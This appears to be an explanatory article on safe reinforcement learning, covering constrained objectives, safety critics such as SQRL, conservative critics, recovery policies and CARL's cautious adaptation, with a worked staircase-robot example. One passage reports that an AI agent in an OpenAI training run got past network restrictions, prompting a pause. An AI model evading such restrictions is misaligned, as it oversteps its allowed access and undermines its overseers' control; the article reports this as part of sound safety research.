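# Safe reinforcement learning with pretraining, fine-tuning and recovery policies trained offline

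## Why learning by trial and error is dangerous, and what prior data can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by acting. It tries an action, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. The agent can learn without examples of correct behaviour, but it has to make mistakes, and on a physical machine a mistake can break the machine or hurt a bystander. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep such events rare. One family of methods gives the agent experience from a simulator or recorded data before it starts, and often adds a second controller that takes over when the first is approaching an unsafe situation.

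### A robot, a door and a staircase

A wheeled robot has to cross a room to reach a door on the far side. Partway across, there is a staircase going down. The *state* is the robot's position, heading and speed at one moment. An *action* is a motor command. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action, such as 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written π, is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state.

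Because the reward comes only at the door, the robot cannot judge a left turn by what it earns a moment later. It needs a *value function*, the total reward it can expect from a state onwards if it keeps to policy π:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s

E stands for the average over random outcomes, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 20 steps away is worth about 0.82 of the same reward now. A related quantity, Q(s, a), is the expected total when the robot first takes action a and follows π afterwards. Much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating Q from experience and shifting the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, actions, rewards, discount factor and probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

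At first the estimates are arbitrary, so the robot has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not know. A classical method is to take a random action a small fraction of the time and the action that looks best otherwise. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, notes that such random actions do not guarantee safety. It also gives the standard statement of the *safe exploration* problem, which is how to build agents that respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation.

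### Why a penalty comes too late

On its first day the robot has no experience that connects the top step with a fall. A penalty in the reward, such as −100 for every fall, has no effect on its behaviour until it first falls. Before then, its estimate of the value of driving over the edge stays where it started, whether the penalty is 100 or a million. One fall probably won't be enough either, since the robot still has to learn how far along the edge the danger extends and at what speeds it can stop.

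Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Learning to be Safe* that an agent must visit unsafe states to learn to be safe. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) observe in *Recovery RL* that an agent exploring to learn its constraints commits a significant number of *constraint violations*, events the designer has marked as unsafe. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that in a simulated car race where the designers allowed no violations, exploration always breaks that limit at first.

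After the first falls, the penalty can deter the robot, but only if it is large enough. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, and the route along the top of the stairs saves 10 steps but carries a 1% chance of a fall. With a penalty of 100, the expected loss from falling is 1 point and the gain is 10, so a robot that maximises reward always takes that route. The detour is worthwhile only if the penalty is above 1,000, and the designer rarely knows the chance of a fall in advance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) similarly warns that an agent facing a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere.

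If the penalty is too large, the staircase robot might learn to stay in its corner. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes the dilemma for a robot reaching around obstacles, where low collision penalties lead to reckless movement and high ones discourage exploration. Heavy penalties for early violations can also trap an agent in a poor solution, according to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025).

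In principle, a penalty could prevent even the first fall. The theoretical analysis in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) shows that an agent could avoid violations with a large enough penalty and an accurate model of how the world responds to its actions, because it can predict the fall and apply the penalty to the prediction. The analysis also assumes that the agent can look up whether any given state is safe. An agent that is just starting to learn has no accurate model, and it has to get one from a source other than its own falls.

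### Cost, and three meanings of "safe"

Researchers often keep harm out of the reward altogether and give it a separate signal, the *cost*. In the simplest case the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is a Markov decision process with such a cost and a budget d:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

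The budget removes the need to decide how many saved steps a fall is worth, because no amount of reward makes an over-budget policy acceptable. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add that separating safety from reward stops an agent from earning a high score through harmful behaviour.

A common way to solve a CMDP is to add a penalty for excess cost and let the algorithm set its weight, λ. The policy maximises reward minus λ times the amount by which cost exceeds d, and λ rises for as long as cost is above d. Bista cautions that this method does not guarantee zero violations during learning, since the policy may break the constraint while λ is still adjusting. A robot with no prior knowledge still has to incur the cost to learn about it.

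The budget in a CMDP also applies to an average, but people who ask for a safe robot usually want something stricter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to write a safety constraint. For present purposes, they can be grouped under three goals: low expected total cost, low probability of any violation, and no violation at all.

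A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost but break a limit on the probability of a violation. Suppose a narrow strip of floor at the top of the stairs is marked unsafe, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every second it spends there. One policy clips the strip for exactly one second on every crossing. Another avoids the strip on 99 crossings out of 100 and gets stuck there for 100 seconds on the remaining one. Ignoring discounting, both have an expected cost of 1 per crossing, so both satisfy a budget of 1. If the requirement is instead that the robot enter the strip on at most 5% of crossings, only the second policy meets it, and neither policy would meet a requirement of zero violations.

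*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a similar small example. An agent can go left, collecting one unit of reward and one of damage each time, or go right and stop. If expected damage is limited to c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c). For c = 5 that probability is 5/6, so about 17% of episodes end with no damage and about 13% with more than 10 units. If the limit of 5 must hold with probability one, the best policy goes left five times and then stops, in every episode.

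The goals are mathematically linked, because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. If the expected number per crossing is at most 0.05, so is the chance of having any. The converse fails, as the example of the robot that gets stuck for 100 seconds shows. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a limit on probability, which is hard to handle directly, with a limit on a sum. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a run of T + 1 steps by assigning 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of having any. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it can rule out policies that meet the probability limit.

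Discounting weakens the link between expected cost and the probability of a violation. With γ = 0.99, a fall 200 steps ahead counts only 13% as much as a fall now, so a policy can stay within a discounted cost budget while its real risk is too high. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that if a violation ends the episode and γ = 1, the expected cost equals the probability of a violation.

Guarantees that hold "with high probability" can be misread as covering every run. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the whole learning process, every policy the agent executes keeps its *expected* cost within budget. As the paper stresses, an individual run can still go over budget, because the limit applies to a policy's average cost across runs.

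Zero violations is the hardest goal, because the agent must recognise danger before it arrives. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) distinguishes this goal from low expected violation, and adds that an agent has to identify states that appear safe but lead to unsafe ones with some probability. A robot travelling at full speed half a metre from the stairs is in such a state, because it has not fallen yet but can no longer brake in time. Thananjeyan and colleagues aim instead for a low probability of violation, partly because stricter constraints may be hard to satisfy when the agent does not know how its environment behaves.

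### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

All three goals apply to a single policy, but an agent executes many policies as it learns. A robot might fall 300 times before it learns a policy that keeps it from falling again. Safety during learning is the stronger requirement that every policy the agent executes, from the first episode to the last, satisfies the constraint. Wendl and colleagues point out that a learner may do its task badly for a while, but it has to stay safe in every episode.

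Experiments show that an algorithm can break safety limits often during training even if its final policy is safe. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty* tested its method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a speed limit as the constraint. The method broke the limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes. The algorithms it was compared with, which learn without a model of the environment, broke it far more often, regardless of how safe their final policies were.

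Harm during training can also occur outside robotics. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past network restrictions, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

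### What the robot can know beforehand

If the robot cannot learn about stairs safely in the room, it has to learn about them earlier. One option is to train it in a simpler *source environment*, where a fall does little damage, before it moves to the *target environment*, the real room. The source is usually a simulator, but Srinivasan and colleagues also mention robots that move slowly and training with a human present. The robot chooses its own actions there, so it can make mistakes and see their consequences. But the two environments differ. If the simulated wheels grip better than the real ones, the robot will brake too late at the real staircase.

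The other option is *offline data*, which consists of previously recorded transitions, each with a state, an action and the result. Data recorded with the real robot on the real floor reflect how well its wheels grip. But the agent cannot find out what would have happened if the robot had turned the other way, and if no recording contains a fall, it has no evidence of what leads to one. Bista's list of hazards includes biased data, missing safety labels and value estimates that favour risky actions nobody tried. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore want failures in the data. Their recordings need not show the task being done well, only a variety of ways to violate the constraints. For their navigation tasks, they produced these recordings by steering the agent at the nearest obstacle. Either source leaves the agent exposed to *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations it trained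 on and those it meets later.

The agent can most directly use this experience to learn a policy. A robot that already drives competently makes fewer wild moves, and its training can continue in the real room, a step known as *fine-tuning*. But pretraining alone does not ensure that the robot will avoid the stairs as fine-tuning changes its policy.

A *safety critic* addresses that gap by estimating the discounted risk of a future violation after a given action in a given state. It is learned much like a value function, with cost in place of reward. It can stay useful when the task changes, since the stairs are equally dangerous whether the robot is heading for the door or the window. A *world model* predicts the next state, so the agent can evaluate an action before taking it. A penalty needs this foresight to work, and the foresight is only as good as the model's predictions.

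Finally, the agent can learn a *backup policy*, which takes control when the *task policy*, the one pursuing the reward, selects an action that looks too risky. For the staircase robot, the backup policy might brake and reverse. It does not have to get the robot to the door, which can make it much easier to learn.

A *shield* is a component that checks each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that fails. The check may use a learned safety critic or a calculation based on a model of the environment.

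### Counting the falls

The most direct measure of safety during learning is the running total of violations since the agent entered the target environment. When some early violations are unavoidable, *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty* also considers how fast that total is rising, since a slower rise means the agent has largely stopped committing violations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead averages cost over separate evaluation runs at each training episode. This estimates how safe each successive policy is, but does not measure how much damage the agent did while learning.

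A low total is easy to achieve by doing nothing, so experiments report task success as well. Thananjeyan and colleagues combine the two in a ratio:

(task successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

The added ones prevent division by zero. The ratio is convenient for ranking methods, but it hides how many successes and falls there were. A robot with 100 successes and 9 falls scores 10.1, and so does a robot with 1,009 successes and 99 falls. A robot that never moves scores 1, which is higher than the score of one that reaches the door 10 times and falls 20 times. The separate counts are more useful to anyone paying for repairs.

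Thananjeyan and colleagues plot their ratio over online training only, which leaves out anything that happened during pretraining or data collection. This is reasonable if the earlier work was done in a simulator, because nothing broke. Using records of past accidents also adds no new harm. If all the methods being compared learn from the same recordings, the violations in those recordings do not affect the ranking.

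The omission is harder to defend when researchers deliberately cause failures on real hardware in order to record them. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data means violating constraints, but they argue that people can design or supervise these violations, and that this spares the robot many uncontrolled ones later. Their supplementary material lists the number of violating states in each dataset. Their argument is reasonable for a gentle bump against a plastic obstacle, but it would be weak for the staircase, because a planned fall does as much damage as an accidental one.

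## SQRL: learning what is unsafe on an easier task

In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues introduced Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning, or SQRL. The agent first practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little damage, and learns to predict which actions lead to failure. It then learns a harder task and uses those predictions to avoid risky actions.

The designer supplies only a 0-or-1 cost, I(s), that marks failures such as a fallen robot or a dropped cube. A rule that detects these failures is easy to write, but the movements that lead to them are much harder to list, and in SQRL the agent learns those for itself. A failure ends the episode in both phases.

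### How the safety critic learns

The discounted risk that the safety critic estimates, written Q(s, a), satisfies a recursion:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. If s is unsafe, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. Otherwise the risk is γ times the average risk one step later. This γ is separate from the discount factor for rewards, and its default value in SQRL is 0.7.

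The staircase robot makes a small example. It can be at A, B or C, each one step closer to the stairs, or it can be at F, where it has fallen. At A, B and C it can stop, which ends the episode safely, or drive on. Driving on takes it from A to B and from B to C. At C, driving on means a tight turn past the top step. Half the time the robot gets past and reaches the door, and half the time it falls. If its policy is always to drive on, the risks are:

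- at F: 1
- at C: 0.7 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.35
- at B: 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245
- at A: 0.7 × 0.245 ≈ 0.172

The agent does not know these probabilities, so a neural network learns the risks from recorded transitions. For each transition, the training algorithm computes the right-hand side of the recursion and moves the network's estimate of Q(s, a) towards it. The first falls raise only the estimate at C. Later updates raise the estimates at B and then A, so the critic learns to predict a fall before it happens.

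The true chance of a fall is 50% from all three positions, since this robot never stops. Discounting lowers the critic's risk estimate when the fall is further away, which limits how early the critic can detect danger. With SQRL's default risk threshold of 0.1, the agent rejects an action that is certain to lead to a fall in six steps (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12) but accepts one that is certain to lead to a fall in seven (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08). Six steps may give a light robot plenty of time to avoid the fall, but a heavy robot moving at speed may need many more.

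Predicting failure further ahead can make a safety critic worse. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained critics to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fail within a fixed number of steps. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked better than 50. Critics with longer horizons were harder to train and became too cautious on terrain unlike the training terrain.

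### Why the critic learns from the policy it constrains

The risk of an action depends on what the robot does next. The table shows the risk of driving on from each position under three policies.

| What the robot does afterwards | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives on | 0.172 | 0.245 | 0.350 |
| Drives on or stops, with equal chance | 0.043 | 0.123 | 0.350 |
| Never takes an action with risk above 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.350 |

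Suppose the robot rejects every action with an estimated risk above 0.1. If its critic was trained on data from a robot that always drives on, it will not leave A. If the data came from a robot that chooses at random, it will go to B and stop. Both critics overestimate the risk, because the constrained robot would stop at C. A critic trained on data from the constrained robot allows it to go as far as C and blocks only the tight turn.

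For this reason, Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic only on recent episodes, in which the agent was already rejecting risky actions. The full record also includes clumsy early policies, under which even a careful action often came shortly before a fall. The critic still needs examples of danger, so during pretraining the agent looks for actions with an estimated risk just under the threshold. These actions are the most informative about where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies.

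This arrangement is circular because the critic's estimates determine the data it learns from. Early in pretraining, the critic gives nearly every action a high risk, so the agent would reject most of the safe ones. The implementation therefore departs from the theory by drawing a′, the next action in the recursion, from the unconstrained policy, although the agent still collects its data with risky actions blocked. In the staircase example, if the unconstrained policy chose at random, the critic would learn the middle row of the table. The resulting error is on the cautious side as long as the unconstrained policy is riskier than the constrained one.

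### Blocking actions and penalising risk

The agent begins the target task with the pretrained policy and the pretrained critic. At each step it draws several candidate actions from the policy and discards those with a risk above the threshold ε. It then picks one of the rest, with a preference for those the policy favours. This is *action masking*. Written as a formula, the masked policy π̄ is:

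π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

If the policy at C drives on with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1, the masked policy always stops. In practice, the agent chooses only among the candidates it samples. If it samples ten, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all of them are to drive on. When no candidate passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, here the turn with a 50% chance of a fall.

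In the experiments, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but kept it from earning much more reward in that episode. Thananjeyan and colleagues, including two of SQRL's authors, later replaced the masked action with one from a learned recovery policy.

Masking alone would leave a policy that keeps proposing bad actions and depends on the critic to catch them. Fine-tuning therefore also penalises predicted risk. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, the policy maximises:

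E[r(s, a) + ν(ε − Q(s, a))]

The weight ν is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which the algorithm adjusts during training like the weight λ in a CMDP. With ν = 10 and ε = 0.1, an action with a risk of 0.35 loses 10 × (0.35 − 0.1) = 2.5 points. This penalty works before the first fall, unlike an ordinary one, because the critic learned to estimate risk during pretraining.

Both ε and the discount factor need tuning for each task. Srinivasan and colleagues tune them during pretraining, since testing a bad value on the target task could cause failures.

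### Three simulated tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues ran all the experiments in simulation. They mainly compared SQRL with soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm it builds on, which received the same pretraining and fine-tuning but had no safety critic. They also tested four earlier methods for safe or risk-averse learning.

The simplest task was navigation in two dimensions. A narrow bridge with a lava pit on each side leads straight to the goal, and random noise disturbs the agent's movements. The agent can also walk around the pits, which is safe but slower. Every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, falling into the pits about 1% of the time.

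In the second task, a four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to run at 0.4 metres per second after pretraining at 0.3. It fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning with SQRL, and about three times as often without the critic. Learning was also steadier with SQRL, because the unconstrained robot kept trying policies that led to early falls and low reward.

Five percent can still mean many falls. Fine-tuning lasted 500,000 steps by default, and a Minitaur episode had at most 500 steps, so there were at least 1,000 episodes. If the 5% is a share of episodes, the robot fell at least 50 times, which might break a physical robot.

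The hardest task was to turn a cube in a five-fingered robot hand without dropping it. The hand practised 90-degree turns and then had to learn 135-degree turns. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but unconstrained training performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this gap to SQRL's policy, which can be too cautious.

A final experiment tested whether the threshold controls how much risk the agent accepts. On the lava task, with stronger noise than before, an agent with ε = 0.05 consistently walked around the pits across several trials, while an agent with ε = 0.2 consistently crossed the bridge. The experiment covers only two values on one simple task, so it shows that a higher threshold makes the agent accept more risk, but not that a threshold of 0.2 produces a failure rate near 20%.

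### What the safety theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove a theorem. Every policy the agent executes during fine-tuning has a discounted probability of failure below ε, provided that four assumptions hold:

1. **Exact critic.** After pretraining, the critic gives the true risk of every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. **No small risks.** An action's chance of leading directly into an unsafe state is either zero or greater than ε.
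3. **Coverage.** The pretraining data include all the states and actions that occur in fine-tuning.
4. **A way out.** In every safe state, some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another safe state.

The proof is by contradiction. If the masked policy's risk were above ε, the policy would at some point have to take an action that can lead directly into an unsafe state. By assumption, any such action does so with probability above ε. An exact critic would therefore rate the action's risk above ε, and the mask would already have removed it.

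The proof depends on the ban on small risks. Suppose that driving along the edge of the stairs carries a 6% chance of a fall at each step. In pretraining, the robot does this for one step and then turns away, so the critic correctly learns a risk of 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042. The new task rewards the robot for staying at the edge. Every step passes a threshold of 0.1 because the critic still estimates the risk of the old policy, but the discounted risk of the new policy is about 0.12, and the chance of a fall within ten steps is 46%.

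The assumption excludes this case, because 6% is neither zero nor above 10%. Physical robots face many such risks. The lava task probably breaks the assumption too, since random noise should make the chance of slipping into a pit shrink gradually with distance. The argument also has a small gap. With a discount factor of 0.7, an action with a 12% chance of an immediate fall and no later risk gets a value of 0.084 and passes the mask, even though 12% is above ε. To close the gap, the smallest nonzero risk allowed would have to be ε/γ, or about 14%.

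The assumption that there is a way out is too weak as stated. Driving on from C satisfies it, because the robot reaches the door half the time. For the mask to work, some action must have a risk below ε, a condition the paper's appendix adds after the proof. A robot going too fast to brake has no such action.

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared a critic trained with SQRL's rule against the known correct answer on a very simple system, a point mass with controllable acceleration. The critic identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of threshold.

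Coverage is difficult because fine-tuning is meant to teach the agent something new. A robot that has practised at 0.3 metres per second has little experience of losing its balance at 0.4. The critic still outputs a number for these states, with no indication that it is a guess. Srinivasan and colleagues leave this problem to future work. A later method, *SEVI* (2026), uses an SQRL-style critic as a baseline and adds an estimate of the critic's uncertainty, so the agent can also reject actions it knows too little about.

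The proof assumes that the dynamics do not change. The critic learns risk from how the source environment responds to actions. If the tight turn at C fails 10% of the time in the simulator, its risk there is 0.07 and the turn is allowed. If the real floor is more slippery and the turn fails half the time, the risk should be 0.35, but a critic that is exact for the simulator still gives 0.07.

SQRL has only experimental support for changed dynamics. In one variant of the Minitaur task, foot friction rose by 25% between pretraining and fine-tuning, and in another experiment friction and body masses varied at random. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the method still worked, but these changes were modest and made only in simulation. Wendl and colleagues later gave a proof that covers changed dynamics for an agent that falls back on a cautious prior policy.

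### Conservative Safety Critics: overestimating risk on purpose

If the critic underestimates risk, the robot can fall, whereas overestimating it only loses the agent some reward. Masking makes underestimates more harmful. Suppose ten available actions all have a true risk of 0.15, and the critic's estimates are scattered around that value. A threshold of 0.1 then allows only actions whose risk the critic has underestimated.

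Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, addressed this problem at the same time as SQRL appeared. They train a safety critic to overestimate risk deliberately, by adding a second term to its loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + α (E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_policy[Q(s, a)])

The target is the right-hand side of the recursion. The added term lowers the estimated risk of actions in the recorded data and raises it for actions the current policy would choose. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, which learns from recorded data and underestimates reward in the same way.

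For a critic that stores a separate value for each action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives:

Q(s, a) = target + α (π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1)

Here β(a | s) is the share of the recorded actions in state s that were a. Suppose that in one state the robot drove on in 20% of the recordings and stopped in 80%, while its current policy drives on 60% of the time. With α = 0.05, the estimated risk of driving on rises by 0.05 × (3 − 1) = 0.10, which is enough to block an action that would otherwise have passed. The estimated risk of stopping falls by 0.025.

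The change is never negative when averaged over the policy's own choices, so the critic overestimates risk on average. It can still underestimate the risk of an individual action if the policy now chooses that action less often than it appears in the recordings. The term adds nothing if the policy's choices match the recordings exactly.

The agent resamples up to 100 times and takes the least risky action. Its risk threshold depends on how often it failed in the previous round of training. If it failed more often than the designer's limit χ, the threshold is negative. No estimated probability of failure can be that low, so the agent takes the lowest-risk candidate anyway. The method also keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

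Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy's chance of failure is at most:

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · m/(1 − γ)²

In this bound, ζ is the error from estimating the failure rate on a limited sample, Δ is how much the critic overestimates, and δ limits how far the policy may move in one update. The quantity m measures how much the new policy's choice of actions can change the risk in any single state. The bound decreases as Δ increases.

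At the settings used in the experiments, the bound is too loose to constrain a probability. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and m = 2, the only general limit that Bharadhwaj and colleagues can give for m, the last term is about 2,800. To cancel it, Δ would have to be about 28, but they cap the risk estimates at 1. The true value of m may be far smaller, but the proof cannot establish that, so evidence that the method works in practice has to come from the experiments.

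Those experiments covered five simulated tasks: a point and a car that each had to avoid traps, a robot arm that had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot that had to walk. Most agents started without pretraining, but the walking robot began with a policy that could already stand. The new method's failure rate was up to 50% lower than that of earlier safe methods, and its task reward was comparable or better. SQRL was not among the methods compared, so the results do not show which of the two critics is safer.

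Lowering the limit χ made failures rarer in every task, but reward also rose more slowly. If the critic overestimates the risk too much, no action passes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore limit resampling to 100 attempts so that the agent does not get stuck. They acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

Even with χ set to zero, there were quite a few failures at first, and the rate dropped only after about 500 episodes. In an additional experiment, Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave the car 1,000 transitions before training, each labeled with whether the car was in a trap, and its failures fell significantly.

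## CARL: adapting cautiously after training in many simulated environments

SQRL's critic does not indicate when its predictions are uncertain. Cautious Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning (CARL) adds such a signal by training an *ensemble*, or group, of world models in varied simulated environments. In the target environment, the agent avoids plans that some of the models predict will end badly. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who drives slowly and takes wide turns until she knows how it responds.

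During pretraining, each episode takes place in a randomly chosen source environment, for example one with a wider or narrower car. Catastrophes, the paper's term for constraint violations, do no damage in these environments and usually do not end the episode, whereas in the target environment they end it immediately. The agent is never told the car's width, so it must infer it from how the car behaves.

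### One planning step

CARL builds on an earlier planning method called PETS, which usually has five neural networks in its ensemble. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a probability distribution over the next state. CARL can also train each network to output the probability of a catastrophe. On a task where a cart has to balance a pole, one planning step works as follows:

1. The planner samples 400 sequences of 25 actions.
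2. For each sequence, it generates many possible futures. It draws a next state from a network's prediction, feeds that state back in with the next action, and continues to the end of the sequence.
3. It scores each sequence by the predicted results.
4. It takes the 40 best sequences, samples similar ones, and repeats the search.
5. The agent carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, observes the result, and plans again.

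In pretraining, the score of an action sequence A is the mean of its N predicted rewards:

R(A) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

In the target environment, the agent uses a more cautious score. Zhang and colleagues propose two. CARL (Reward) counts only the worst outcomes:

R_γ(A) = (1/N) Σ rᵢ, summed over outcomes with rᵢ ≤ v₁₀₀₋γ

Here v₁₀₀₋γ is the (100 − γ)th percentile of the predicted rewards. The caution parameter γ ranges from 0 to 100 and is unrelated to the discount factor. At γ = 0 every outcome counts, and at γ = 50, the value used in the paper, only the worst half counts.

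Suppose the staircase robot has two plans, each with five predicted outcomes. One prediction for the short route ends in a fall.

| Plan | Predicted rewards | Mean | Score at γ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route along the stairs | −16, 20, 21, 22, 23 | 14 | 5.0 |
| Detour | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12 | 6.6 |

The short route has the better mean, but its three worst outcomes add up to 25, compared with 33 for the detour, so the cautious robot takes the detour. Dividing these sums by five instead of three would not change the choice, because both plans are scored on the same number of outcomes.

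This score can detect danger only if danger lowers the reward. CARL (State) instead penalises predicted catastrophes directly:

R_λ(A) = R(A) − λ g(A)

g(A) = Σ (share of networks with a catastrophe probability above β), summed over the steps of the plan

Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.5 and λ to 10,000 times the number of networks. Each warning, meaning one network above the threshold at one step, therefore lowers a plan's score by 10,000 points. If one of the five networks gives a warning at one step of the short route, its score drops from 14 to −9,986. The detour has no warnings, so it still scores 12. The penalty is so large that a single warning nearly rules out a plan. If every plan has warnings, the planner chooses one with as few as possible, much as SQRL falls back on the action with the lowest estimated risk.

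Because of the threshold, one network's high prediction can trigger the penalty, while a moderate risk predicted by all five networks can go unpenalized. If all five predict a 40% chance of a fall, there is no penalty. If one predicts 60% and the others predict zero, the plan loses 10,000 points, even though the average is only 12%.

After acting, the agent adds its new experience to the pretraining data and continues to train the models on the combined data. As the range of their predictions narrows, fewer plans look dangerous and the agent can act less cautiously.

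### Why the source environments have to vary

Suppose the staircase robot practises only on a floor where it always needs 30 centimetres to stop. All five networks learn that distance. On a more slippery floor, they would all still predict 30 centimetres, and the robot would drive over the edge with no warning.

Suppose the simulator changes the floor between episodes, so that the stopping distance ranges from 20 to 50 centimetres. Because the robot cannot observe which floor it is on, the same state and action lead to different results in the training data, and the ensemble has to predict a range. When the robot is 40 centimetres from the stairs, some predicted outcomes of continuing end in a fall, which lowers the cautious score. The range can show up as a wide distribution within each network or as disagreement between networks. CARL (Reward) responds to both because it samples outcomes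 from the networks' distributions.

Zhang and colleagues checked this on a simulated car. They gave the models a fixed series of driving commands at several stages of pretraining and compared the predicted paths with the true paths of cars of different widths. The predictions matched the spread of true paths more closely as pretraining progressed.

The networks can still all make the same mistake, because they learn from the same simulator and data. If the robot could stop within 50 centimetres on every simulated floor, the training data contain no evidence that a robot 60 centimetres from the stairs could fall. The networks may happen to disagree outside their training range, but training doesn't ensure this.

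Later experiments on real robots support the use of disagreement as a warning, within limits. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, measured how much randomised simulators disagreed about the next state, and added that amount to the cost during training:

adjusted cost = c(s, a) + λ · (variance of the predicted next state across simulators)

The resulting policies were tested on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged robot, with ten. Policies from ordinary training on randomised simulators met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. SPiDR's policies met the limit on both.

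SPiDR's safety proof requires the added penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the mismatch between simulation and reality, which simulated data alone cannot confirm. As and colleagues note that their measure works especially well when the real environment is close to the simulated ones. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, that effect causes no variance and so adds no penalty, whatever the value of λ. The measure may still help in practice. On a simulated race car whose training simulator lacked some effects present in the test, SPiDR was the only method compared that met the limit, possibly because fast manoeuvres are sensitive to many physical properties at once, so penalising them also reduces risks that the simulators do not include. Wendl and colleagues later used model uncertainty in a safety proof for learning that continues in the target environment.

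### Four simulated tests of CARL

Zhang and colleagues tested CARL on four tasks, all in simulation. Most of the targets lay outside the range of the source environments.

| Task | Source environments | Targets outside the range | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | Pole falls below the cart, or cart leaves the rail |
| Running with one disabled joint (half-cheetah) | Random choice of joint | A joint held out of pretraining, the front foot | Head touches the floor |
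| Driving a car around a corner | Car width 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.125, 0.15, 0.175, 0.2 | Car touches the road boundary |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255, 0.0275, 0.028, 0.0285, 0.029 | Hand drops a ball |

The agents had ten episodes to adapt, or 15 rounds of 35 attempts in the task with the balls. The most informative baseline used the same pretraining and fine-tuning as CARL but chose actions by the ordinary mean score, so any difference in results comes from CARL's caution. A second baseline, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, trains a policy against an opponent that disturbs the robot. It had 2 or 20 times as many pretraining episodes as CARL. A third used meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt after a few updates, and had 1,500 times as many pretraining episodes as CARL.

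The clearest result came from the car. At a width of 0.2, twice the largest in pretraining, only CARL (State) made the turn. It drove slowly and swung wide, and it collided less often as it adapted. The other methods hit the boundary in nearly every episode.

On the half-cheetah, CARL (State) had the fewest catastrophes and earned a reward of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for the version without caution and 750 for CARL (Reward). On the hand task, CARL (State) dropped the balls less often than the version without caution at all six sizes tested, and earned more reward at five of them. CARL (Reward) dropped them more often than either. On these tasks, predicting catastrophes directly evidently works better than relying on low predicted reward.

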